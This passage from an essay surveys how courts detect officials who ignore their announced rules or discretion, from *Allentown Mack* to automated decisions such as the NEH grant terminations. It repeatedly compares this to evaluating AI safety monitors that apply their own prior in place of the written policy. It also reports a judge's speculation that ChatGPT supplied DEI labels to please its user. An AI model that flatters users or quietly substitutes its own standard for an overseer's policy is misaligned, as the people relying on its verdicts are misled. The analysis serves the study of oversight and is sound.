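Chief Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues agreed that the Board had misapplied its standard, but thought the standard itself irrational. The Board required the same reasonable doubt for a poll as for refusing to deal with the union, so an employer could hold a poll only when it already had enough evidence to stop dealing with the union without one. Scalia and the other four justices found this puzzling but lawful. They reasoned that an employer might want a fair vote before breaking with a union, if only to avoid antagonizing the workers who still supported it.

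Justice Breyer, also joined by three colleagues, denied that the Board had departed from its standard. He thought the majority had relied on the dictionary meaning of "doubt" when the important word was "objective", since the full test required a doubt "based on objective considerations". The Board's decisions had explained for decades what counted as objective, and labor lawyers presumably knew this. The Board distrusted statements made in job interviews, because applicants tend to say what a prospective employer wants to hear, and one worker's report of what others thought. If these explanations were part of the standard, the official who discounted Marsh and Bloch was following it. Breyer added that agencies normally have wide freedom to interpret their own rules.

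Scalia replied that "objective" describes where evidence comes from, not how strong it must be. He also refused to extend an agency's freedom to interpret rules to its findings of fact, because the agency could then justify any unsupported finding by saying it had reinterpreted its standard. At least one academic seems to have agreed with Breyer, judging by the subtitle of Allen's *Judicial Review Gone Awry* (1999), in which the Court "rewrites" the Board's standard.

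Breyer has a point on the facts. A worker who complains about the union to a manager deciding whether to hire him gives the manager rather little evidence of his real views, and the majority played this down. But Breyer argued only that the majority had misidentified the standard the Board announced, which leaves intact the principle that an agency must apply the standard it announces. An evaluator of an AI monitor can face the same dispute. If the operator has supplemented a short policy with examples and past rulings, a verdict that seems to depart from the policy may follow those additions faithfully, so the evaluator has to settle what the rule includes before testing whether the monitor follows it.

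### Following a policy too rigidly

The Board was supposed to apply a fixed standard. Many officials instead have a discretion, a power to choose among several lawful outcomes. Officials who handle thousands of applications usually adopt a policy to guide their choices, which makes them quicker and more consistent. But they may then follow the policy automatically and stop exercising their discretion, which English lawyers call fettering a discretion.

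The leading authority is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), reported in 1971. A 1966 statute provided that the Board of Trade, and later the minister, "may" make grants toward new industrial equipment, normally 20% of the cost. The department decided not to pay grants for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen delivered its industrial gases in metal cylinders that cost about £20 each. It spent more than £4 million on them in three years, so the rule denied it at least £800,000 in grants. The company argued that the minister had no right to bind himself in advance.

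The company lost on this point. Lord Reid found nothing in the statute about when the minister should or should not pay a grant, so the minister was free to adopt a limiting rule. A department that has dealt with many similar applications, he wrote, will almost certainly have developed a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. Applying such a rule is unlawful only if the authority refuses to listen to "anyone with something new to say", though it need not hold an oral hearing. The minister's staff had carefully considered everything the company had to say, and Reid had no doubt that they would continue to do so.

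Reid took the distinction from a 1919 case about a wharf on the Thames. In that case, Lord Justice Bankes contrasted a tribunal that tells applicants its policy and asks whether their case is exceptional with one that decides never to hear a certain kind of application. Viscount Dilhorne, who agreed with the result in *British Oxygen*, doubted whether the distinction suited such a scheme. He thought it "somewhat pointless" to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy, though companies could still ask the minister to change it. His doubt is reasonable, since an official can listen to every applicant and still never depart from the policy.

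Most AI monitors have no discretion to fetter, and their operators want them to apply the rule every time. The nearest equivalent to fettering is ignoring an exception written into the rule. The moderation rule in *RuleSafe-VL* allows posts that condemn sexual violence, so a monitor that flagged every post about sexual violence would apply a cruder rule than the written one.

### Letting another body decide

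An official might also let somebody else make the decision. In *Lavender* (1970) a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The local authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the minister of housing and local government. His policy was not to allow digging on such land unless the minister of agriculture dropped his objection. The objection stood, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal. Justice Willis quashed the decision. The housing minister could consult his colleague and give great weight to the answer, but parliament had made him responsible for the decision, and his policy gave his colleague a veto. Lawyers call this fault acting under dictation, even when nobody has given an order. Cirell and Bennett, in *The CPAs Achilles heel*, cite *Lavender* for the principle that a body may not ordinarily adopt a policy of doing what another body wants.

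A dispute over the London borough of Ealing shows how far an official body may rely on another's decision. The Audit Commission, which then rated English councils, had given Ealing enough points for a "good" rating. But its rules capped any council with no stars for social care at "weak", and a separate inspectorate had given Ealing none. In February 2005 a High Court judge held that the commission had failed to "apply its own mind" and that the downgrade followed automatically from the inspectorate's decision, as Kenny reported in *Audit Commission’s judgement was wrong, High Court rules*.

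The Court of Appeal reversed this three months later. According to the summary in *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council*, it found no unlawful delegation because the inspectorate was itself a statutory body with a duty to assess social care. The case differs only slightly from *Lavender*, where the housing minister had also chosen his own policy. The difference seems to be that the minister of agriculture in effect decided whether the company could dig, which was not his job. The inspectorate did its own job of rating the quality of a service, and the commission had decided what a bad rating should mean for the council.

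### Discretion that nobody exercised

English courts usually infer a failure to exercise discretion from something that displaced it, such as a rigid policy or another body's wishes. German law names the failure itself *Ermessensnichtgebrauch*, or non-use of discretion, and bases it on section 40 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act. The German text, reproduced in lexmea's *§ 40 VwVfG*, both requires an authority to exercise its discretion ("hat ... auszuüben", or "has to exercise") and limits how it does so, though English translations tend to present only the limit.

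Section 114 of the act on the administrative courts requires judges to check whether the authority overstepped the limits of its discretion or used it for a purpose other than the one the power was given for. The section does not mention an authority that never used its discretion, but German courts treat that as a fault too, relying on the duty in section 40.

Typically the authority wrongly believes that it has no choice. Suppose a statute provides that a building office "may" order an owner to demolish an unapproved shed, and the office tells the owner that the law requires demolition. The office could lawfully have chosen demolition, but it never made a choice, so the owner lost the chance that it would let the shed stand. In 2004 the German Federal Administrative Court considered a statute that made deportation orders automatic after certain criminal sentences. It held that the authorities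 could expel EU citizens with a right of free movement only after an individual decision, so an office that had treated expulsion as automatic had failed to exercise its discretion as required.

German law distinguishes this fault from incomplete consideration. According to the note on the 1980 Günter Wallraff case, from an administrative court in Cologne, in the University of Texas School of Law's *Administrative Law*, a discretionary decision is unlawful if the authority has not considered all the essential facts. That resembles the neglect of a mandatory consideration in *Peko-Wallsend*. The distinction matters in practice because section 114 lets an authority supplement its reasoning during the court case. An authority that overlooked one point can sometimes repair its decision this way, but one that exercised no discretion generally cannot, because it has no reasoning to supplement.

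Sometimes the circumstances leave an authority only one lawful choice. Germany's Federal Administrative Court (2017), in *Judgment of 1 June 2017*, considered a bicycle track built without the required planning approval. A nature conservation authority normally has discretion over whether to stop people from using such a track, but the court held that this discretion generally becomes a duty if there are concrete fears that use will do considerable further harm. A monitor applying a clear prohibition is in much the same position. The German category fits better where a policy asks for an individual assessment, which German law is reluctant to leave to full automation.

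The table sorts these faults by what replaced the rule or the discretion. An AI monitor's prior is its private standard, but it also partly reflects another's will, because the company that trained the model put it there.

| What replaced the rule | What the overseer did | Leading example |
|---|---|---|
| A private standard | Announced one test and applied a stricter one | *Allentown Mack*: the Board asked for "reasonable doubt" but demanded much more |
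| A rigid policy | Refused to hear any argument for an exception | *British Oxygen*: the £25 rule survived because officials had listened |
| Another's will | Let someone else settle the question | *Lavender*: the minister of agriculture had a veto over a planning appeal |
| Nothing | Made no choice, usually in the belief that none existed | Sections 40 and 114 in Germany: an office treats "may" as "must" |

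## How courts prove that a rule was ignored, and when it matters

An official who applied a private standard, or who never made a choice at all, seldom admits it in the decision. The challenger has to prove the fault from evidence such as the written reasons, the file and the timing of events, or sometimes from the result alone. Judges have also limited how far they will inquire into the official's thinking. Even a challenger who proves that the official ignored the rule may lose, because courts often let a decision stand if the fault made no difference to it.

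### What the reasons leave out

Many Australian statutes require a tribunal to set out its findings on the material facts. In *Yusuf* (2001) the High Court held that if such a tribunal does not mention a matter, a court may infer that the tribunal did not regard it as material. If the law required the tribunal to consider that matter, the omission is good evidence of an error.

In May 2026, the Federal Court of Australia held in *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v DVRL* that a tribunal's otherwise extensive reasons did not show that it had complied with a binding ministerial direction. The direction required the tribunal to assess the risk posed by a refugee from West Papua who had been imprisoned for manslaughter and wanted a protection visa. Australia had no real prospect of removing him and could not lawfully keep him in detention, so he would live in the community with or without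 the visa. The tribunal accepted that a protection visa would give him support that his bridging visa did not, and that this support was directly relevant to his risk of reoffending. It then refused the visa without comparing his risk under the two visas, because it thought it did not have to. The judges did not need to guess at the tribunal's thinking, because its own findings had made the comparison necessary.

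An omission from an official's written reasons can be innocent. In the High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff S22/2025 v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), an official declined to restore an Iraqi refugee's visa and wrote that the minister would separately consider the "type of visa" he should hold next. The law allowed only one type, which carried compulsory monitoring conditions that the official did not mention. The refugee argued that the official had misunderstood the consequences of the refusal or never considered them. The Court thought the wording clumsy at worst and repeated a settled warning against combing an official's reasons for mistakes. It inferred from the department's internal messages that the official knew which visa would follow, very probably on the same day. The internal records thus showed that the official knew more than he wrote, unlike the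 file in *Peko-Wallsend*, which proved what the minister had missed.

### Time taken and patterns across cases

A record of how long a decision took can discredit written reasons that look faultless. In *Carrascalao* the minister would have had to read about 16 pages a minute, with no time left to think, and by Donnelly's account he made the second decision seven minutes after the first. American judges have been more reluctant to draw this inference. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a member of the Board of Immigration Appeals recorded more than 50 decisions in one day, or about one every ten minutes over nine hours. A federal appeals court held that the pace alone did not prove the member had skipped the required review.

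Patterns across many decisions are harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the figures should have been. An official who refuses nearly every application may have a closed mind or may have received mostly weak applications. In *ALA15* (2016), an asylum seeker alleged apparent bias because an Australian judge had decided nearly all of about 250 immigration cases in the government's favor. The appeal court rejected the complaint because the raw numbers meant little without an analysis of the cases. The survey of Labor Board decisions in *Allentown Mack* was more informative because it related the outcomes to the kind of evidence employers had offered. Similarly, the share of posts that an AI monitor flags could be high because the monitor ignores its policy or because many posts break the policy.

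### A stock paragraph in a disability case

In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered a paragraph that a government agency had written for its officials to insert into their decisions. Christine Bjornson had undergone what appeared to be nine operations on her brain and spine. She testified that she had excruciating headaches four or five days a week and spent most of each day lying down. She could receive disability benefits only if she was unable to work full time. A doctor hired by a state agency examined her and reported that she could sit, stand and walk for a total of three hours in an eight-hour day. An employment expert testified that she could not hold any job if she had to lie down for even an hour a day at irregular times. The case therefore depended largely on whether to believe her.

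The administrative law judge who heard the case did not, and instead used the stock paragraph. It accepted that her condition could cause such symptoms but rejected her account of their severity "to the extent" that it was inconsistent with "the above residual functional capacity assessment". A residual functional capacity assessment is the agency's estimate of how much work a person can do.

Judge Posner noted that the estimate came later in the decision, not above. He was more troubled by the order of reasoning. An official usually has to decide how far to believe a claimant about her pain before he can estimate how much work she can do. In the stock paragraph, the estimate comes first and is then used to judge her honesty, which Posner wrote "gets things backwards." An official who reasoned this way would disbelieve every claimant whose account conflicted with his estimate. When the court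 asked the government's lawyer what the paragraph meant, he admitted that he did not know.

Posner thought this official had started from the belief that Bjornson was exaggerating and had based his estimate on it, so the paragraph misdescribed the official's own reasoning. Posner did not go so far as to read it as an admission that the official had decided first and looked for reasons later. An earlier appeals court, which Posner quoted, had complained that the agency used similar wording against numerous claimants, almost regardless of whether it fitted their cases. Wording used this routinely is poor evidence of how an official reached a particular decision.

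The court therefore examined the rest of the decision and found it no better. The official had treated Bjornson's ability to wash, dress and shop as a sign that she could hold a job. He suggested that the examining doctor might have exaggerated out of sympathy for a patient, although the doctor had seen her only once, at the state's request. He dismissed one doctor's opinion that she could not work, on the ground that the question was for the agency to decide, but then relied on another doctor's opinion that she could. The court reversed the decision and sent the case back.

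Stock wording does not by itself invalidate a decision. In a later case, summarized in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Loveless v. Colvin*, the official used the agency's standard language but also gave reasons from the evidence for his disbelief, and the court upheld the decision. In another disability case, quoted in the Indiana Lawyer, the Seventh Circuit said such language is "meaningless boilerplate" if the official offers no further explanation.

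### Inferring the fault from the result

The leading case on what a court can do when an official gives no reasons is the High Court of Australia's *Avon Downs Proprietary Limited v Federal Commissioner of Taxation*, which Justice Dixon decided in 1949. A small private company had lost £6,196 over several years and wanted to deduct the loss from its income for the year ending in June 1944, which would have left it with a taxable income of £147. Parliament had just restricted such deductions, because people were buying failed companies for their tax losses. The company had to satisfy the tax commissioner that its shareholders from the loss years still held at least a quarter of the voting power on the last day of the tax year.

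The old shareholders had sold most of their shares two weeks before that day and kept 1,000. The buyers had 2,907 shares and had also lent the company £2,000, which would give them an extra vote for every pound once they became members. The old shareholders had 1,000 of 3,907 votes (just over a quarter) if the buyers were not yet members, and 1,000 of 5,907 (about 17%) if they were. The company first told the commissioner that the buyers were shareholders and sent him a board resolution approving the transfers. After he refused the deduction, it explained that the board meeting had never taken place and that nobody had entered the buyers in the register in time. The commissioner refused again and gave no reasons.

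Dixon held that the official's silence did not protect the decision from review. A court may start by assuming that the official asked the right question, applied the law correctly and considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. If the result looks unreasonable on that assumption, the court may infer that the assumption is false, even without knowing exactly where the official went wrong. The argument resembles a proof by contradiction, except that the result is only improbable on the assumption, not impossible.

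Dixon did not draw the inference in this case, and the company lost. The company had given the commissioner two incompatible accounts, and although Dixon was willing to believe the second, the commissioner was entitled "to be sceptical and silent". An official who asked the right question could have reached the same result, so the result did not show that the commissioner had asked the wrong one. Lord Keith stated an English version of the principle in the *Lonrho* case of 1989, where the challenger also lost. He said that if the known facts point overwhelmingly to a different decision, an official who gives no reasons cannot complain when a court infers that he had no rational reason.

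The inference is stronger when fewer results are lawful. When a monitor passes the wine question under the prohibitive alcohol policy, an evaluator can be sure that something went wrong. A court can stop there, since any of the possible errors may be enough to invalidate a decision, but an evaluator usually has to find out which error occurred, because a monitor that misread the policy needs a different remedy from one that did not use it.

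### The bar on questioning officials

American courts seldom allow parties to ask officials whether they considered something, although that is an obvious way to find out. Courts start from the presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials did their duty properly unless there is clear evidence that they did not.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused more than a million applications to sell flavored e-cigarette products. The manufacturers accused it of secretly requiring particular kinds of long or controlled studies after telling them that other rigorous evidence might be enough. They had found a July 2021 internal memorandum that called the absence of such studies a "fatal flaw". The FDA had since replaced the memorandum and assured the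 Court that it had not relied on the old one. The Court presumed that this was true and found that the FDA had not changed its position on the evidence required.

The bar on asking officials about their reasoning comes from a long dispute over the fees that agents charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that the secretary of agriculture had set maximum fees without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this would be unlawful if true. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," but accepted that subordinates could sift and analyze the evidence first. The secretary then had to testify, and said he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift and had taken the agents' briefs home to read.

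The dispute returned to the Court several times. By 1941 lawyers had questioned the secretary at length about how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought officials who decide cases deserved the same respect. The 1941 ruling removed the most direct way of proving that the secretary had neglected his duty to consider the evidence, which the Court had imposed in 1936.

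*Overton Park* left two exceptions. A court may allow questions if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior, or if the official made no formal findings at the time, since there may then be no other way to review the decision. The second exception gives officials a good reason to write their findings down, although they can write findings without having thought about them.

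### Reasons supplied afterward and reasons invented for show

The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) that a government agency's lawyers cannot defend its decision on grounds the agency did not rely on at the time. Without this rule, the official's actual reasoning would hardly matter. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they bought during the company's reorganization. It relied on court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not go so far. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its expertise supported the same result. The Court refused to consider this argument because the Commission had not decided on that ground.

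Under *Chenery*, an agency may reach the same result again as long as it does the reasoning itself. The Commission reconsidered, refused the managers again, relying on its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. In *Bjornson* the government's brief broke the *Chenery* rule by arguing that medical evidence from after June 2005 was irrelevant, although the official who decided the case had ruled that he could consider it.

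An official who gives a false reason at the time of the decision can still satisfy *Chenery*. In 2018 the secretary of commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support his choice. But Chief Justice Roberts, who was in that majority, joined the other four justices in refusing to accept Ross's explanation.

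The record showed that Ross began pursuing a citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights interested him. His staff looked for an agency that would request the question, and the Justice Department did so only after they approached it and helped with the wording. The department then declined to meet census officials who thought they could supply better data another way. Roberts concluded that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He wrote that an official may have unstated motives as well as the stated one, but here the sole stated reason did not explain the decision. The Court sent the matter back, and the administration dropped the question within weeks.

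The Supreme Court had blocked Ross's deposition, so the challengers proved this with emails, drafts and the testimony of his subordinates. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now look for hidden motives. That worry is fair, and the decision should be read in light of its unusually full record.

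### Reviewing the justification in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada instead asks whether the reasons an official gave can justify the decision. *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies living under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but the statute excludes children of an "employee in Canada of a foreign government". The registrar of citizenship decided that this phrase covered spies and cancelled his certificate.

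The Court ruled for Vavilov. The registrar had not addressed a neighboring provision and earlier court decisions suggesting that the exclusion applied only to people with diplomatic privileges and immunities. The majority explained that a reviewing court should look for a rational chain of analysis that the facts and the law can support. The court reads the reasons in light of the file and the parties' arguments, but it may not supply better reasons of its own. Reasons that merely repeat the statute, summarize the arguments and state a conclusion will rarely be enough.

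Nobody had to show what the registrar was thinking. Under *Vavilov*, a sincere decision fails if the reasons do not support it, and a decision made on a hunch can survive if they do. The Canadian judges still left some role for the official's thinking, adding that a failure to grapple with a central argument may cast doubt on whether the official was alert to the issue at all. But the method is more reliable for giving the affected person a justification than for detecting that a rule played no part in the decision. It would be least useful for detecting such a failure in an overseer that can easily produce plausible reasons for any verdict.

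### Whether the fault changed the outcome

Suppose the council approved the riverside houses without looking at the flood maps, but the maps show the site safely on high ground. Setting the approval aside might then only cause delay. To apply the requirement of materiality, an early form of which Justice Mason stated in *Peko-Wallsend*, judges have to consider what the official would have decided without the error.

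Courts can easily tell whether an error affected the outcome if the decision has two independent grounds. In *Hossain* (2018) an Australian tribunal refused a man a visa because he applied late and because he owed the government money. It had misapplied the test for excusing late applications, but the debt alone was enough for a refusal, so the High Court let the decision stand.

Decisions that weigh many factors are much harder. In 2024 the High Court considered the case of a Vietnamese man, known as LPDT, who had lost his visa after serious drug offenses. A binding direction listed the factors that the tribunal had to weigh. McDonald-Norman (2024) recounts in *What If?* that the tribunal counted a category of especially serious crimes against him, although he had committed none of them. It also found, without evidence, that he had reoffended after a written warning about his visa. The Federal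 Court thought these mistakes immaterial because so much else weighed against him and so little in his favor.

All seven High Court judges disagreed. According to the summary in the High Court of Australia's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), the question was whether the decision "could realistically have been different" without the error. The challenger has to prove this, but any chance that is not fanciful or improbable is enough. The mistakes met this test because they had fed into the tribunal's weighing. To find them harmless, a court would have had to weigh the man's crimes itself, which was the tribunal's job. Administrative Law Matters' *New Material* notes that bias and an unreasonable final result automatically count as material, and that a court may still let a decision stand if the outcome would inevitably have been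 the same.

English law is now more favorable to officials. Judges used to refuse a remedy on this ground only if the decision would inevitably have been the same without the error. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse one if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the challenger would not have been substantially different. The court may disregard this requirement for reasons of exceptional public interest. In the litigation over Heathrow's third runway, the Court of Appeal warned that judges applying the section must still avoid assessing the merits, and that they will often be unable to say what a government would have decided if it had followed the law.

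Judges do not put figures on these tests, but an example with figures shows how they differ. If there was a one-in-five chance that the council would have refused the houses after reading the maps, an Australian court would set the approval aside, because that is a realistic possibility. An English court might well leave the approval in place, because a four-in-five chance of the same decision could count as highly likely.

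Either test can excuse an overseer that never uses its rule. If an AI monitor's prior agrees with its policy in most cases, a court reviewing those cases one at a time could find the monitor's failure to use the policy harmless in every one. Materiality helps decide whether to undo a particular verdict, but it doesn't establish whether the monitor follows its policy.

American law has two conflicting rules on whether an agency's error matters. Under *Chenery*, a court that finds a fault in an agency's reasoning should normally send the decision back to the agency. But the Administrative Procedure Act also requires courts to take "due account" of whether an error did any harm. The two rules conflicted in *Wages and White Lion*. The FDA had told e-cigarette manufacturers that their marketing plans, which set out how they would keep the products away from minors, would be "critical" to their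 applications. It then left the plans unread "for the sake of efficiency", because in its experience such measures could not save an otherwise inadequate application.

The FDA did not ask the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn the lower court's finding that this was an error, but argued that the error was harmless because the agency had later read and refused very similar plans from other manufacturers. The appeals court had rejected this argument, holding that an agency's error is harmless only if the law would have required the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously called that test too strict. For example, sending a case back is pointless if the agency made many sound findings and one unsound one that clearly did not affect the result.

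The justices were also wary of the FDA's position, which could let courts uphold any flawed decision that the agency would probably have repeated. They quoted Judge Friendly's view that a court should generally send a decision back even if there is a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result by other reasoning. The FDA had cited no earlier case in which the Court excused a legal error because of the agency's later decision. The Court left the appeals court to reconsider the question with little additional guidance, as The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) observed.

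The later refusals are some evidence of what the FDA would have done, but they are not independent, because an agency that has already turned down many applications without reading the plans has an interest in concluding that the plans would not have mattered.

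## Court rulings on decisions made by or with machines

In all the cases so far, a person made the challenged decision. When software produces all or most of the decision, a court may first have to settle whether anyone made a decision.

### A letter that nobody meant to send

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to both men and then typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued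 the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether the office had already cancelled the interest. They all read the letter as Pintarich did. But the officer testified that he had not read it before it went out and had not expected the sentence about interest. He had also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington concluded that nobody had made a decision about the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they took this test from an earlier immigration case. The judges in that case had no doubt that the official had reached a conclusion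 and disagreed only about when it became final.

The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mismatch was "unlikely to arise very often". Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted this. Departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He asked instead whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the outward act as a decision. The letter to Pintarich passed this test, though a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. Kerr pointed out that a court's order is still a decision even when it does not express what the judge intended. If an agency could disown a letter because of what its officer had been thinking, nobody, including the bank that had lent Pintarich the money,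 could safely rely on its letters.

Kerr's test suits automated decisions better, though the majority's view has some support in the statute. The statute allowed the office to cancel this kind of interest only if it was satisfied of certain matters, and nobody had considered them. The majority also conceded that their definition might not fit every legal issue. That concession is important because the definition could harm people if courts applied it to software that decides alone. An agency could disown a favorable output, as the office did with Pintarich, and a person whom the software refused might have no "decision" to challenge.

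The High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal. Parliament has dealt with the problem mostly one statute at a time. The Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr cited, already allowed computer programs to make decisions that stand as the agency's own, and the Migration Act has a similar provision for the immigration minister. Under such a provision, a court need not look for a mental process. Robodebt was a scheme in which software calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual incomes. The royal commission that investigated it recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in 2023, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024. From December 10, 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organizations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make decisions with a significant effect on people.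 This will help people find out that software was involved, but it will not settle whether the output is legally a decision.

### How ChatGPT helped to end the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and public education. Outside experts, staff and an advisory council normally assess an application before the agency's chair approves it. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders received nearly identical notices ending their grants, worth over $100 million in total. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for the grant holders in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her opinion describes how the grants came to be terminated.

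In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated how closely each grant awarded since January 2021 related to DEI and a few similar subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the president's office, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

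Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT would interpret the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

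ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitization of old Boston Pops concerts. For the concerts, it explained that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI. It also answered yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but no for a program in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war.

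The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On April 1 he asked Fox to spare any project whose "DEI rationale" showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's typed signature. One version alleged that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether anyone had complied. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

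The court might never have learned about ChatGPT from the government's own account. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon found this record inadequate and ordered the government to supplement it, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. She relied partly on the census case, in which emails and drafts had also revealed what the official explanation concealed. The grant holders' lawyers were also able to question Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath, an advantage over the census challengers, who never got to question the secretary.

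### What the court decided about the grants

McMahon found the terminations unlawful on three grounds. The first was that DOGE lacked authority, because Congress had given power over the grants to the NEH's chair and no statute gave DOGE any. McDonald's name on the notices was "simply a fig leaf", because Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions.

The terminations also violated freedom of speech. The government may decide what kinds of work to fund, but it may not cancel a grant because it dislikes the views the work seems to express, or because a political opponent's administration awarded it. The terminations also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which white men killed Black people in Louisiana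 in 1873. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the film counted as DEI and explained that it was "focused on a singular race".

The government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument. Fox had selected the tool, written the question and copied the answers into his lists. The government could not name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. She held that once officials adopt a model's classifications in their official actions, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

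The grant holders had also argued that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, the test the Supreme Court applied in *State Farm*. That was the natural ground for attacking an undefined criterion, but McMahon expressly left it undecided. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that such claims about grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Some of the grant holders conceded that those orders appeared to block this claim, and the grant holders could get the same remedy on their other grounds. McMahon declared the terminations void and permanently barred the government from giving effect to them, but she did not order it to pay any money.

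The judgment is therefore a weaker precedent on the use of AI than its facts suggest. McMahon mocked many of ChatGPT's explanations, but the government lost for other reasons. When it argued that the court would have to examine whether each project really concerned DEI, she replied that this made no difference, because the label led to termination whether or not it was correct. If Fox had written a precise definition and ChatGPT had followed it perfectly, DOGE would still have lacked authority and would still have discriminated against the disfavored views, though with fewer projects mislabeled.

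McMahon also speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but the evidence she described does not establish it. ChatGPT answered no for the West Texas program, so it did not agree every time. Fox could have learned more by asking it about the same projects under two different definitions of DEI and comparing the answers.

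### Facial recognition software that the police had not checked

Fox did not find out how ChatGPT interpreted his question. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that a police force had a legal duty to investigate its software before relying on it.

South Wales Police had been testing cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that the cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, near a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. If the software found no match, it deleted the person's facial data almost at once. If it found a possible match, an officer compared the two images before the police approached anyone.

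The court found the scheme unlawful partly because the rules left individual officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection assessment had not dealt with this problem. The court also found that the police had breached their duty to have due regard to equality. An expert witness for Bridges had explained that such software may misidentify women or members of ethnic minorities more often if the developer trained it on too few of their faces. The police had never tried to find out whether their system did this.

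The lower court had excused the police because there was no clear evidence of bias. The appeal judges thought this missed the purpose of the duty, which requires a public body to take reasonable steps to discover what it does not yet know. They understood why the manufacturer kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but this did not help the police, who could not delegate their duty to the manufacturer. Having an officer check every match was not enough either, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

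The court did not find that the software was biased. In 2023 the British government's National Physical Laboratory published tests of newer facial recognition software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. When the software was set to require a fairly close resemblance before reporting a match, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups. At lower settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. Equal treatment therefore depended on a setting that the police controlled, and they could hardly have known this without a test.

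### Automated checks on relief grants in South Africa

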